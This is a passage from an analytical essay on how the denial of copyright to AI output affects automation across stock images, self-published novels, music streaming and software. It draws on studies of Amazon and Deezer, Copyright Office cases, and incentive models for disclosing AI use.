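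The lack of copyright doesn't seem to have held AI images back much. The library sets one price for every picture and pays the seller 33 percent of the net price of each licence, so sellers earn as much from licensing an AI image as a photograph. Sellers had to label AI images, so buyers knew which ones they were. An American business could often have copied an AI image from another website for free, but that image would already have been used. Buyers in this market strongly prefer pictures that nobody has used before, because fresh images help their pages rank higher in search results.

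The effects varied by subject. Pictures of recognisable people need a signed release from the person shown, which is hard to get if a generator has produced the likeness. Artists who worked without AI cut their output of these pictures less than their output of subjects such as landscapes or objects, so a legal requirement other than copyright may have protected some human work. In small niche markets, production shifted almost completely to AI.

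The study's estimates may overstate how far human work declined overall, because many artists sell in several categories. Photographers who lost sales to AI could have switched to pictures of branded products, where the library still banned AI, and so raised the numbers in the control group. The study also does not measure the effect of the human authorship requirement, which applied equally to both groups of categories before and after December 2022.

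### Novels on Amazon

Readers of self-published novels on Amazon usually can't tell which books contain AI text. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 14,419 of these novels, released between January 2023 and March 2026 in romance, crime, fantasy and similar genres. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text. The researchers ran the full text of each book through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and matched the results with daily sales.

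The table covers each book's launch window, meaning any pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale.

| Share of the text that Pangram flagged | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The books with the most AI text earned about half as much per title as those with none. As with the puzzle book, using AI can still raise profit if it cuts costs by more than it cuts revenue. We can't infer φ from the lower revenue, because readers may like these books less regardless of who is free to copy them.

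The figures in the table are averages over more than three years, so they don't show the steep rise over that period. Books with more than 25 percent AI text had almost no sales in early 2023, but by the second quarter of 2026 they accounted for about 20 percent of the copies sold. The most successful sold 80,431 copies in its first year for $643,000, and the 15 highest earners each brought in at least $220,000. These are the amounts readers paid, so the authors received less.

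Most sales are much smaller. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a press report that an author known as "Coral Hart" published more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies. That averages around 250 copies per book, so a copier would gain little from any one title.

### What the detector can and can't show

In validation tests, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of human-written texts and missed 0.14 percent of AI-written ones. These rates are low, but a novel contains many passages. If Pangram checks 200 passages in a book that a person wrote unaided, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

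1 − 0.9996<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.08

About 8 percent of purely human books of that length would then land in the middle row of the table. A human book would need more than 50 false alarms to reach the bottom row, which almost never happens by chance. It could happen if the detector consistently flagged one writer's style as AI, since its errors would no longer be independent. If an author rewrote AI text until it passed as human, the book would land in the top row.

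The bottom row also includes books that AI may have written only in part. A book qualifies if Pangram labels at least a little over a quarter of its passages as anything other than human-written. Raising the cutoff to 50 percent lowers the share of titles from 20 to 15 percent and the share of revenue from 11.3 to 7.1 percent. Many of these novels must contain chapters that a person wrote and owns, so, as with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a rival cannot lawfully reprint the whole book.

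In an earlier study, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran AI detection on 1,000-word book previews. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, the study found that new book releases almost tripled after 2022, and that the books flagged as AI had lower ratings and weaker sales. Previews are easier to check than whole novels, but checking only previews misses books whose authors wrote the opening themselves and generated the rest.

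### What happened to books without AI text

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books diluted the market, meaning the number of titles grew faster than the money readers spent on them. In their data, the catalogue of released books was 38 times as large by early 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, while quarterly revenue was about nine times as large.

The first of these numbers overstates the increase in new releases. The data start with books released in January 2023, so even a constant rate of release would have made the catalogue 13 times as large after 13 quarters. The remaining growth means that self-publishers released, on average, about three times as many books per quarter as at the start, which roughly agrees with Reimers and Waldfogel.

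The comparison of launch windows is better evidence because it gives every book the same time on sale. Among books with no AI text, average revenue per title was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of the eight genre groups. In the eighth group, fantasy, supernatural and horror, it rose by 35 percent. AI text appeared last in that group and was least common there, which makes a general market decline a less likely explanation for the drop in the others.

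Other explanations are possible. More people may also be writing novels without AI, which would leave fewer readers for each book. Successful authors may have started using AI and so left the group without AI text, which would lower that group's average even if readers' habits had not changed. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational and note that readers may have gained from wider choice and lower prices.

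AI text spread quickly even though American law withholds copyright from it, so the lack of protection did not prevent automation here, though it may have reduced it. The main gap in the evidence is that there is no similar market where AI novels have full copyright. With that protection, their share of sales might have reached 25 percent instead of 20, or it might have been the same. Authors who conceal their use of AI may also keep some of the benefit of copyright.

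### How a royalty pool pays

Many of these novels are available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, where readers pay a monthly fee to borrow as many books as they like. Amazon divides a sum of money, called a royalty pool, among the authors according to how much subscribers read. Music streaming services use a similar system.

In a pool, the platform pays suppliers for use under a contract, so it can pay for a book that has no copyright just as it pays for any other. If a stranger lawfully posts the same text elsewhere, subscribers have little reason to look for it, because they have already paid and borrowing another book costs them nothing. Copying would do more damage if someone uploaded the book to the same pool, but the platform can remove duplicates under its own rules. So φ should be high in a pool, even for purely AI-generated work.

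Pools also spread the effect of AI books to people who never lose a reader. Let P be the size of the pool, H the number of pages subscribers read in human-written books and A the number they read in AI books. Human writers together receive

P × H / (H + A)

The table works this out for a pool of $100,000.

| Situation | Human pages read | AI pages read | Payment per page | Human writers receive |
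|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI books | 20 million | 0 | 0.50 cents | $100,000 |
| AI books add to reading | 20 million | 5 million | 0.40 cents | $80,000 |
| AI books replace some reading | 15 million | 5 million | 0.50 cents | $75,000 |
| The same, but the platform refuses to pay for AI books | 15 million | 5 million | 0.67 cents | $100,000 |

In the second row, subscribers read as many human-written pages as before, yet human writers lose a fifth of their income. In a bookshop, an extra sale of an AI book wouldn't reduce a novelist's income if her readers still bought her book. The loss is smaller if AI books attract new subscribers and Amazon enlarges the pool, but it would have to grow by 25 percent to restore human writers' original $100,000.

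A producer of AI books needs very few readers to make a profit. At 0.40 cents a page, a 250-page novel that 100 subscribers finish earns $100. If it cost $20 to generate, the producer makes $80 and has a reason to upload another, while a person who spent three months writing a novel can't live on the same sales.

The Amazon data fit this account, though weakly. Books without AI text sell more than books with a lot of it, but their lead in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where Kindle Unlimited is common. Chakrabarty and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the subscription service caused the difference, because they had only eight groups of genres and compared those at the two ends of the range. Differences between readers could also explain it. Romance readers, for example, might both borrow more books and mind AI text less.

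### AI songs on Deezer

The French music streaming service Deezer says it receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that they made up more than half of all new uploads on the busiest days of June 2026, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. But AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of what people play on the service.

Even this overstates how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer estimates that up to 85 percent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone used bots or similar tricks to collect royalties. At 85 percent, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays.

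The fraud works because a pool pays by use. If a service pays $3 per thousand plays, someone who has bots play one song a million times would earn $3,000 but would be easy to catch. If they instead generate 500 songs and have the bots play each one 2,000 times, they earn the same amount and no single song stands out. Before AI, getting 500 songs took far more money or effort. Copyright doesn't affect this fraud, because nobody wants to copy songs that only bots play.

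In 2025 Deezer began to label AI tracks and leave them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It also excludes manipulated plays from royalty calculations. In July 2026 it said it would delete AI tracks that are used for fraud or that nobody has played for at least six months. A switch that lets listeners hide AI music from their searches is due before the end of 2026 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

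These rules have not stopped people from making and uploading AI songs. Deezer tagged over 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and by mid-October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million from recommendations since launching its detection tool. So it must have found more than 25 million in the first nine and a half months of 2026, about twice as many as in all of 2025. In July, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that AI tracks had passed half of daily uploads for the first time.

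There are two likely reasons. Uploaders can send the same file to many services at once, so one fairly small service's rules hardly affect whether they generate a song. And fraudsters who use bots to play the music don't need anyone to recommend it.

The rules may have had more effect on listening. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says in RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) that the service filters out 99.9 percent of AI music. Some still reaches listeners, who can find it through search or a shared link. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that 57 percent of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, according to Deezer's internal data, although 74 percent of streaming users in a survey believed they had none. The 57 percent figure is consistent with the low share of plays, since a single AI track in a playlist is enough to count.

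On Amazon, AI novels carry no labels and take a fifth of sales. It is hard to say how much of the difference between Amazon and Deezer comes from Deezer's rules without comparing Deezer to a streaming service that treats AI music like any other. Deezer's listeners choose from decades of recorded music, while the Amazon study includes only books released since 2023. New songs by unknown musicians also get few plays, whether or not they are made with AI.

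Deezer's uploads are also an imperfect test of American copyright law, because the service has subscribers in many countries, including Britain, which gives AI-made recordings some protection.

### Platform rules compared with copyright

The picture library is the clearest evidence that a platform's rules can greatly change the amount of AI output. When it admitted AI images in some categories, the number of new images there rose by 78 percent compared with the categories where it kept its ban. Copyright law was the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. The comparison also gives a rough estimate of what a ban achieves, because the control group was the categories that kept it.

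No measured effect of copyright on the amount of AI output is nearly as large as this. The 32 percent fall on freelance websites was in prices, which could have fallen whether clients ordered more AI art or less. On present evidence, platform rules have changed the amount of AI output more than copyright has, at least on the platforms that enforce them.

This last condition matters because a ban may only move output elsewhere. In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that AI had written most of it. A publisher can keep AI novels off its own list, but the author of a rejected book can self-publish it on Amazon the same day. Rejecting a book therefore protects the publisher's own authors more than it protects novelists in general.

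Requiring labels is a milder rule, and its effect is less certain. In the Deezer survey, 80 percent of people wanted services to label AI music, but people who want a label may still play the song. Buyers at the picture library saw the labels and still bought AI images. Goldberg and Lam think that labels and the legal requirements for pictures of people may have helped human and AI work to coexist. They could not test the effect of labels, because the library required them on all AI images.

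Copyright could also be working through the platforms. A company that wants exclusive rights may reject work that can't be copyrighted, and this would look like a platform rule even though copyright was the reason for it. The picture library is not an example, because it admitted AI images even though it requires sellers to own their content outright, and the categories it closed to those images involved brand names.

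The comparison could also understate the effect of withholding copyright. Platforms changed their rules on known dates, so researchers could compare the market before and after. The human authorship requirement was in force throughout, so any AI projects it kept from starting are missing from these counts. Such projects would probably be expensive, whereas the markets in these studies mostly sell cheap pictures, songs and novels.

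Platforms also set rules for their own reasons, which only sometimes favour human workers. The picture library sold 39 percent more images after it began accepting AI images, so it has a strong reason to keep accepting them. A streaming service earns the same subscription fee however many songs it carries, and 90,000 extra tracks a day mostly bring it storage costs, fraud and complaints. If listeners began to choose a service for its AI music, Deezer would have a reason to start recommending that music.

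## Can firms regain copyright by adding human work, or by hiding the AI's part?

A firm that wants both the low cost of AI generation and copyright can pay a person to select, arrange or edit the AI material until the result qualifies for protection, or it can leave its use of AI undisclosed.

### The most the rule can cost

If a firm can regain copyright by adding human work, the human authorship requirement costs it either the price of that work or the income it would lose to copiers, whichever is smaller. Suppose a product would earn $100,000 under full copyright and has a capture share of 0.7 without it, so that copiers take $30,000. If $2,000 of editing restored full copyright, the firm would pay for the editing and lose only that amount. If the editing cost $40,000, the firm would skip it and accept the $30,000 loss.

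Editing often protects only the edits, however. Suppose the $2,000 of editing wins back only half of the lost revenue. The firm still loses $15,000 to copiers, so the rule costs it $17,000. In general, if human work costs K and raises the capture share from φ to φ<sub>K</sub>, the rule costs the smaller of

(1 − φ)R and K + (1 − φ<sub>K</sub>)R

If the AI version is as good as the human one, the firm automates when this cost is less than C<sub>H</sub> − C<sub>A</sub>, the amount it saves by using AI.

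### Ten minutes of editing

A picture called "A Single Piece of American Cheese" shows how small K can be. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, chose one of three generated images, a surreal face with spaghetti for hair. He then edited it by inpainting, in which the generator redoes one part of a picture and leaves the rest alone. *Cheese and AI* (Patry, 2025) reports that he did this more than 35 times in ten minutes, adding internal organs, a third eye and some melting cheese. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture in August 2024 but registered it on 30 January 2025. Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling* reports that the office reversed its decision after reviewing a video of Keirsey at work.

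Invoke said it wanted to find the "floor" for copyright in AI-assisted work. Ten minutes of editing costs $10 at $60 an hour, but Invoke also had to challenge a refusal, and it wrote a 17-page paper about the process. Patry doubts that many applicants will have tools and lawyers like Invoke's. Invoke had an extra reason to spend the money, because the registration also advertised its software, as *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) points out.

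A large firm could spread the legal costs over many pictures. If it paid a lawyer $20,000 to design a procedure and then used it for 1,000 pictures, each would cost $20 in legal fees and $10 in editing.

### What the human work protects

Invoke claimed copyright in how Keirsey selected and arranged the inpainted parts, but not in any single part. Someone who reprints the whole picture as a poster probably infringes, because the poster copies the arrangement, but cutting out the melting cheese and using it elsewhere probably doesn't infringe. This protection may be nearly as good as full copyright for a poster seller. It is worth much less to a toy company, which needs to stop rivals from making the same character in a different pose.

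The toy company would do better to start with a human drawing. Kashtanova, who made *Zarya of the Dawn*, created the picture "Rose Enigma" by giving the image generator Stable Diffusion a hand drawing and a prompt. The Copyright Office registered the final image but excluded everything non-human from the claim, according to IPWatchdog's *The U.S. Copyright Office, GenAI, and the Advancement of Culture* (2025). If a designer draws a toy character and a generator adds the colour and shading, a rival who copies the character's shape is copying the designer's work.

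Starting with human material doesn't guarantee registration, though. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI tool render it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The office refused several times to register the image because it thought the tool had generated the expressive elements. Sahni's company sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) calls it unclear what the office would want Sahni to disclaim, since he took the photograph and chose the style. Even if the company wins, the court might only order the office to look at the facts more closely.

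The table uses invented costs and capture shares to compare four ways of making the puzzle book and the toy character. Retouching gives the toy company little protection because a rival can copy the character without the retouched details.

| Method | Puzzle book: human work | φ | Profit | Toy character: human work | φ | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human artists only | $8,000 | 1 | $2,000 | $100,000 | 1 | $900,000 |
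| AI only | none | 0.4 | $3,800 | none | 0.4 | $395,000 |
| AI, then human retouching | $500 | 0.9 | $8,300 | $10,000 | 0.5 | $485,000 |
| Human drawings, then AI | $2,000 | 0.95 | $7,300 | $30,000 | 0.95 | $915,000 |

The publisher chooses retouching and the toy company chooses drawings. If AI output had full copyright, both would use AI alone, so withholding copyright creates $500 of human work at the publisher and $30,000 at the toy company. But the toy company's designers used to earn $100,000. The lack of copyright saved their jobs when the company had to choose between AI and human artists. Once the company can mix the two, the designers lose 70 percent of the work.

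### Real work or token work?

The Copyright Office looks for creative choices rather than hours worked, so a firm has no legal reason to buy more human work than it needs for protection. The game publisher with a hundred characters might once have paid illustrators for a day's work on each, or 800 hours in all. If ten minutes of human work on each character were enough for protection, the total would fall to about 17 hours.

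When a picture is valuable, firms will probably use more human work than the minimum needed for copyright. The more of a character a person draws, the more of it the firm can defend in court. That extra protection is easily worth another week of drawing for a $1 million character, but not another hour for a stock picture that earns $40. The rule should therefore redirect automation towards a mixture of human and AI work mainly at the expensive end of the market, and lead to token edits or none elsewhere.

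Firms also need evidence of what their employees did. Invoke's software keeps Provenance Records by default. These log the models, reference images and settings a user chose, and save each accepted change as a separate layer. Patry thinks the office relented because Invoke could show Keirsey's choices this way. Records matter in China too, where the designer of the butterfly-shaped chair lost because she could not show enough creative input.

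In the economists' volume that Lutes edited, Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that courts may have to rely on such records if nobody can tell AI work from human work by looking at it. They warn that the expense may outweigh the benefits. The records may also become less convincing, because an AI agent that can operate the software could make the same 35 changes from somebody's account.

### Gans's defence of prompts

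In *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, written the day after the office published its January 2025 report on AI output, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the office is wrong to treat prompting differently from other creative work. He sees an AI system as a tool like a camera or a paintbrush, and thinks a person who generates hundreds of pictures and publishes the best one has done something valuable. He mentions prize-winning wildlife photographs that are funny only because of what the animal happened to do. The photographer holds the copyright in such a picture, but a person whose prompt produces an equally funny one by luck does not.

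The office answers that the photographer chose the angle, location, speed and exposure. It considers how much control a person has over the result, rather than whether the result is predictable. Gans replies that cameras now make many of these choices. A phone, for example, may focus the shot and pick the best of several frames.

The cheese picture strengthens his case, because inpainting also uses prompts. Jason Allen made 624 attempts and got no rights in the image Midjourney generated, while Keirsey registered an arrangement of generated parts after ten minutes. Keirsey had decided which areas to redo and how they should fit together. That may be a sound legal distinction, but it gives firms a reason to have employees make edits that customers may not want instead of writing better prompts.

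Gans would give full copyright to anyone who claims to have authored a work with AI. This would raise φ to about 1 for nearly all commercial AI output, so copyright law would no longer slow automation. He accepts Waldfogel's point that creative works need less protection when AI makes them cheaper to produce, so his objection is most persuasive for output that takes a lot of skilled prompting.

### When does it pay to admit using AI?

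A firm that hides its use of AI avoids the cost of adding human work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) requires applicants to disclose AI material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. But the office receives about half a million applications a year. According to Chauvet and Mottahed's *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (2025), it generally accepts what applicants tell it unless their statements are implausible or conflict with other information. In *AI and the visual arts* (2025), Wang and Turner Lee object that the office can't tell AI parts from human ones without disclosure, and that artists have a reason not to disclose because they would get fewer rights.

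In the two best-known cases, publicity revealed the use of AI. The Copyright Office learned from social media that AI had generated the pictures in *Zarya of the Dawn*. Allen's application didn't mention Midjourney, but the national press had covered his prize. A company that sells unsigned wallpaper patterns is much less likely to attract attention.

Reimers and Waldfogel explain the incentive in Lutes. Let p be the chance that someone detects the AI, F everything the firm loses if that happens, and G the gain from claiming full rights. A firm that cares only about money will disclose its use of AI if

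pF > G

Return to the $100,000 product. Suppose that a firm caught lying loses the $30,000 of revenue that its false claim protected, pays a $2,500 fine, and has wasted $100,000 on a lawsuit. F is then $132,500. The gain from lying is whatever honesty would have cost, so it depends on how cheaply the firm could have obtained real protection:

| What the honest firm does | Cost of honesty (G) | Chance of detection needed for honesty to pay |
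|---|---|---|
| Adds no human work | $30,000 | 23% |
| Pays for editing that wins back half the lost revenue | $17,000 | 13% |
| Pays for editing that restores full copyright | $2,000 | 1.5% |

Because firms can regain copyright through cheap editing, they have much less reason to lie about using AI. But cheap editing also means that the rule does less to slow automation. If a government required more human work for copyright, firms would have a stronger reason to hide the AI's part.

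If nobody can detect AI work, the chance of being caught, p, is close to zero, and no realistic penalty will deter a dishonest firm. That firm keeps full copyright, so the rule reduces protection only for honest firms. Big companies are probably more careful than anonymous sellers, because more employees know how a work was made and could reveal it.

Some sellers can deter copying without lying. Copyright in human work exists without registration, so a seller can publish a generated picture and say nothing about how it was made. Suppose a rival could earn $5,000 by copying it but sees a 30 percent chance that a person made it, in which case a lawsuit would cost the rival $40,000. The expected loss of $12,000 is more than the gain, so the rival doesn't copy the picture.

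### What happens in court

Hiding the AI's part is riskier when an accused copier contests the claim in court. The owner of an American work normally has to register it before suing. The registration certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid, but the defendant can challenge it. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the defendant can ask for sketches, project files, prompts and the artist's account history with an AI company, and can question the artist under oath. An illustrator who drew a picture by hand can often produce rough versions of it, but a firm that generated the picture has to admit it, invent evidence or drop the case.

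But the defendant needs some reason to suspect AI. In a Pennsylvania case, the photographer Nick Vedros sued a company that sells puppies for using his photograph of a dog and a cat. According to Reed Smith's *This Is Not the Defense You're Looking For*, the court rejected the argument that Vedros should lose his copyright because AI could have created something similar.

If a defendant alleges that the owner knowingly put false information in the application, the court must ask the head of the Copyright Office whether the truth would have led to a refusal. This procedure predates the dispute over AI. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights to Request* (2026) records a request that a Massachusetts court made in January 2026 about a builder's brochure, whose designer had allegedly failed to disclose that other people supplied the text and photographs. That lawsuit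 began in 2020, so a false registration can remain useful for years before anyone tests it.

The court can disregard a registration that contains false information only if the applicant actually knew the information was false and the truth would have led to a refusal. An artist who sincerely shares Gans's view of prompts may therefore have a defence. Wang and Turner Lee expect some artists to leave AI out of their applications because they hold this view, without meaning to deceive anyone.

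The direct penalties are mild, so a firm that never sues has little to fear from them. Chauvet and Mottahed put the maximum fine for a knowingly false statement at $2,500. The office can cancel a registration, but Kashtanova received a new certificate for the human parts of the comic, roughly what full disclosure would have produced from the start. In the example, F drops to $32,500 if the firm is caught without a lawsuit. A firm that could not restore its rights by editing would then disclose its use of AI only if the chance of detection were above 92 percent.

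### Detectors and labels

Detectors could raise that chance, at least for text. At the error rates in the tests described earlier, Pangram would wrongly flag about 200 of 500,000 human-written texts and miss about 70 of 50,000 AI-written ones. An office that screened applications this way would still have to give the roughly 200 wrongly flagged writers a chance to defend themselves.

Even a perfect AI detector would not settle who owns a work. It could show that a generator produced every part of the cheese picture, but Keirsey claimed copyright in how he had put the parts together. A detector might also flag an ordinary photograph because the phone used AI to sharpen it.

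Labelling laws put the burden on AI companies and platforms instead. China's rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden ones in the file data. California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators passed in 2024 and later postponed until August 2026, applies to providers of generators with more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden markers in images, video and audio, and offer the public a free tool to check for them. The law doesn't cover text, so it would not identify the AI novels on Amazon.

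Neither law determines who owns copyright, but labels make a false claim easier to expose, which raises p, and help copiers identify pictures that may be free to take, which lowers φ. Labels could therefore make the American rule slow automation more. But taking a screenshot removes information hidden in the file data, and people can run some generators on their own computers and disable the marking.

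### Proving that a person made it

Another approach is to let human creators prove that they made a work, since they have more reason to provide evidence than AI users have to disclose their AI use. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, argue that governments should support such verification because workers need it to charge more for human work. They want credentials that workers can take from one platform to another, and independent checks that don't expose workers' private information.

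Buyers seem willing to pay more for human work. McGurk and Khachaturov cite experiments in which people valued the same picture more when its label said a human had made it. In one auction study, even slight AI involvement made people value an artwork much less. This gives sellers another reason to hide their use of AI. Ten minutes of editing might restore copyright without restoring the higher price, so a seller who wants that price may have to keep AI out of the work entirely.

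Verification would protect human jobs by raising what human work earns (R<sub>H</sub>), rather than by reducing what AI work earns, as the copyright rule does. It is uncertain how many jobs this would protect. Cara, an online portfolio site that bans AI images, shows that some artists and viewers want a separate market, but McGurk and Khachaturov don't treat it as evidence of a lasting price difference. They also doubt that the market for verified human work could support everyone whom AI displaces. Proving that work is human would also take artists money or time. If the proof cost $20 a picture, an illustrator who sells portraits for $500 could easily afford it, but one who draws $30 leaflets could not.

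## Can secrecy and contracts replace copyright in software and AI models?

AI now writes most of the new code at some large companies, although American copyright may not cover much of it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* reports that Anthropic's lead engineer has said the company's AI model, Claude, wrote most of Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic sells.

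The share elsewhere is harder to establish. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 programmers and managers, who estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. Some of that code has a human author, since programmers don't forfeit copyright by using AI for help.

Engineers at Google have to approve AI code, but approval alone probably doesn't make them its authors, just as choosing a picture from Midjourney's output didn't make Jason Allen its author. An engineer who rewrites or creatively arranges parts of the code may own those contributions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026) describes companies in many industries giving up copyright, "knowingly or not", because AI coding is so fast.

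### Code that never leaves the server

Many companies run their software on their own servers. A dentist who uses an online booking program sees its screens in a browser but never receives the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. This keeps rivals from copying the code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Copyright matters more when customers install the program on their own computers, because without copyright a rival may sell exact copies.

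The earlier formula for a head start can show the difference, with one change to allow for not knowing when copiers will arrive. Suppose they are equally likely to arrive in any month and take m years on average. The expected capture share is then

φ = 1 − (1 − s) × τ / (τ + m)

As before, τ is the average time a dollar of revenue takes to come in, and s is the share of revenue the seller keeps after copiers arrive. The delays in the table are invented, and the calculations use τ = 3 years and s = 0.3.

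| Where the code is | AI-written: average delay | φ | Human-written: average delay | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the seller's servers | 5 years | 0.74 | 5 years | 0.74 |
| On customers' computers | 3 months | 0.35 | 3 years | 0.65 |
| Leaked online at launch | None | 0.30 | 18 months | 0.53 |

The first row is the same for both kinds of code because rivals have to build their own version either way, and copyright doesn't stop them from writing a program that does the same job. As with databases, the seller gives up nothing by automating, so any saving makes it worthwhile.

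Suppose an installed program would earn $1 million if nobody could copy it, but the risk of copying lowers its expected revenue to $650,000 if programmers write it and $350,000 if AI does. A company would still automate if doing so saved $400,000 on programmers, but not if it saved only $200,000. The human authorship requirement could therefore slow automation in installed software, though the effect is weaker because programmers' pay is often a large part of the cost of software.

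### Records, reviewers and secrets

Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* (July 2026) reports that companies have begun to adapt by documenting what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets. (Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it.) This looks like the redirection that the toy company example predicted, with human work going where ownership is worth most.

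But firms also need people to check the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents made programming more productive, but reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision, so the gains did not fully carry through to output or employment. A company worried about bugs in its payment system would keep engineers on it even if AI code had full copyright protection. So it is hard to say how much of the human involvement Law360 describes is due to copyright.

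Secrecy also has limits, because a rival may lawfully discover the secret independently or reverse-engineer a product it has bought. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, write that courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering.

AI makes it easier to develop the same software independently and to reverse engineer a competitor's product. OpenAI's terms warn customers that other people may receive similar output. If two companies ask the same AI system for a program that prevents double-booked dental appointments, they may get much the same code without copying each other. An AI agent can also try out a competitor's website and write software that does the same things.

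If this cut the average delay for the server program from five years to two, φ would fall from 0.74 to 0.58. It would fall just as far for human-written code, so the company would have no new reason to hire programmers.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code in a routine software update. Other people soon republished the code, which was 512,000 lines long according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Will Anthropic stop boasting its “100% vibe coded” computer programs* (2026).

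The Innovation Attorney argues in *The Claude Source Code Leak* that the leak severely weakened any trade secret claim, since Anthropic itself had published the code. Anthropic instead sent copyright takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets copyright owners ask a website to remove copies without first going to court. The notices removed more than 8,000 copies from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Mondaq's *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright*.

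The takedown notices worked even though no court had decided whether Anthropic owned the code. If Claude wrote most of it, much of it may have had no copyright, and the notices may have protected code that a court would have let anyone copy. This gives a large company a practical advantage, because a website can remove a file in minutes and the person who posted it may not want to argue with Anthropic's lawyers.

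*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* explains that the notices covered direct copies in the programming language TypeScript. But within hours of the leak, a developer had used AI to rewrite the whole program in another language, Python. Translating a copyrighted work normally requires the owner's permission, except for any parts that have no copyright.

The leak probably hurt Anthropic much less than it would have hurt a company that sells only code. Anthropic lost the secrecy of the software around its AI models, but not of the models themselves. Anyone who copied Claude Code still needed a model to do the programming, and Anthropic charges for access to its own.

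### An open-source library rewritten by AI

Open-source developers publish their code, so they can't use secrecy. They let anyone use, change and share the code under a licence. Some licences, known as copyleft, require people who distribute a changed version to share it on the same terms. These conditions depend on copyright, because a person who breaks them loses permission to copy the code. If a section of the code has no copyright, a company can copy it without permission and ignore the conditions.

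AI also makes it easier to avoid the licence conditions on human-written code. In early 2026, programmers began arguing about chardet, a Python library that detects a file's text encoding. Meeker recounts in *The Chardet Controversy* that Mark Pilgrim created the library in 2006 and released it under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. Its current maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used Claude to rewrite it and released the new version under the MIT licence, which lets companies use the code in closed products.

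Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. LWN, a news site for Linux users, quotes Pilgrim as saying that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the original, so this was not a clean-room rewrite. In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies a program and describes what it does, and then a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. The separation helps to show that the second team didn't copy anything.

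In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Blanchard replied that he had started from an empty repository, kept the old source out of Claude's reach and told it not to base anything on code under such licences. Claude's training data probably still included chardet, because the library is so widely used, but prior exposure to a work isn't infringement. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring the new chardet to keep the old licence. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), he noted that nobody had identified any copyrightable expression surviving from the earlier versions.

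If Claude determined most of the new code, copyright may not protect much of it, and the MIT licence depends on copyright too. A company could then take the code without even keeping the notice that the licence requires.

Programmers could always rewrite a library by hand, but the cost protected many copyleft projects. Suppose a company would gain $20,000 from using a library in a closed product. It won't pay programmers $150,000 to rewrite the library, but it will pay $2,000 for an AI to do it.

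When rivals can use AI to rewrite software quickly and cheaply, companies also have less reason to employ human programmers to obtain copyright, so the human authorship requirement slows automation less. In the table, human-written code on customers' computers had a φ of 0.65 because rivals took three years to produce their own version. If AI lets them do it in six months, φ falls to 0.40. AI-written code has a φ of 0.35, so a company with the $1 million program would lose only about $50,000 in revenue by automating, instead of $300,000.

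### Who owns a chatbot's answers?

AI developers face a similar problem with what their models produce. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer probably has no copyright in its chatbot's answers, because the developer contributed no human expression to them. A user may own part of an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI assign their customers whatever rights the companies have in the output, "if any".

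The paper reaches a similar conclusion about a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the numbers. Copyright may protect the software that runs the model, but competitors can usually write or use another program that does the same job.

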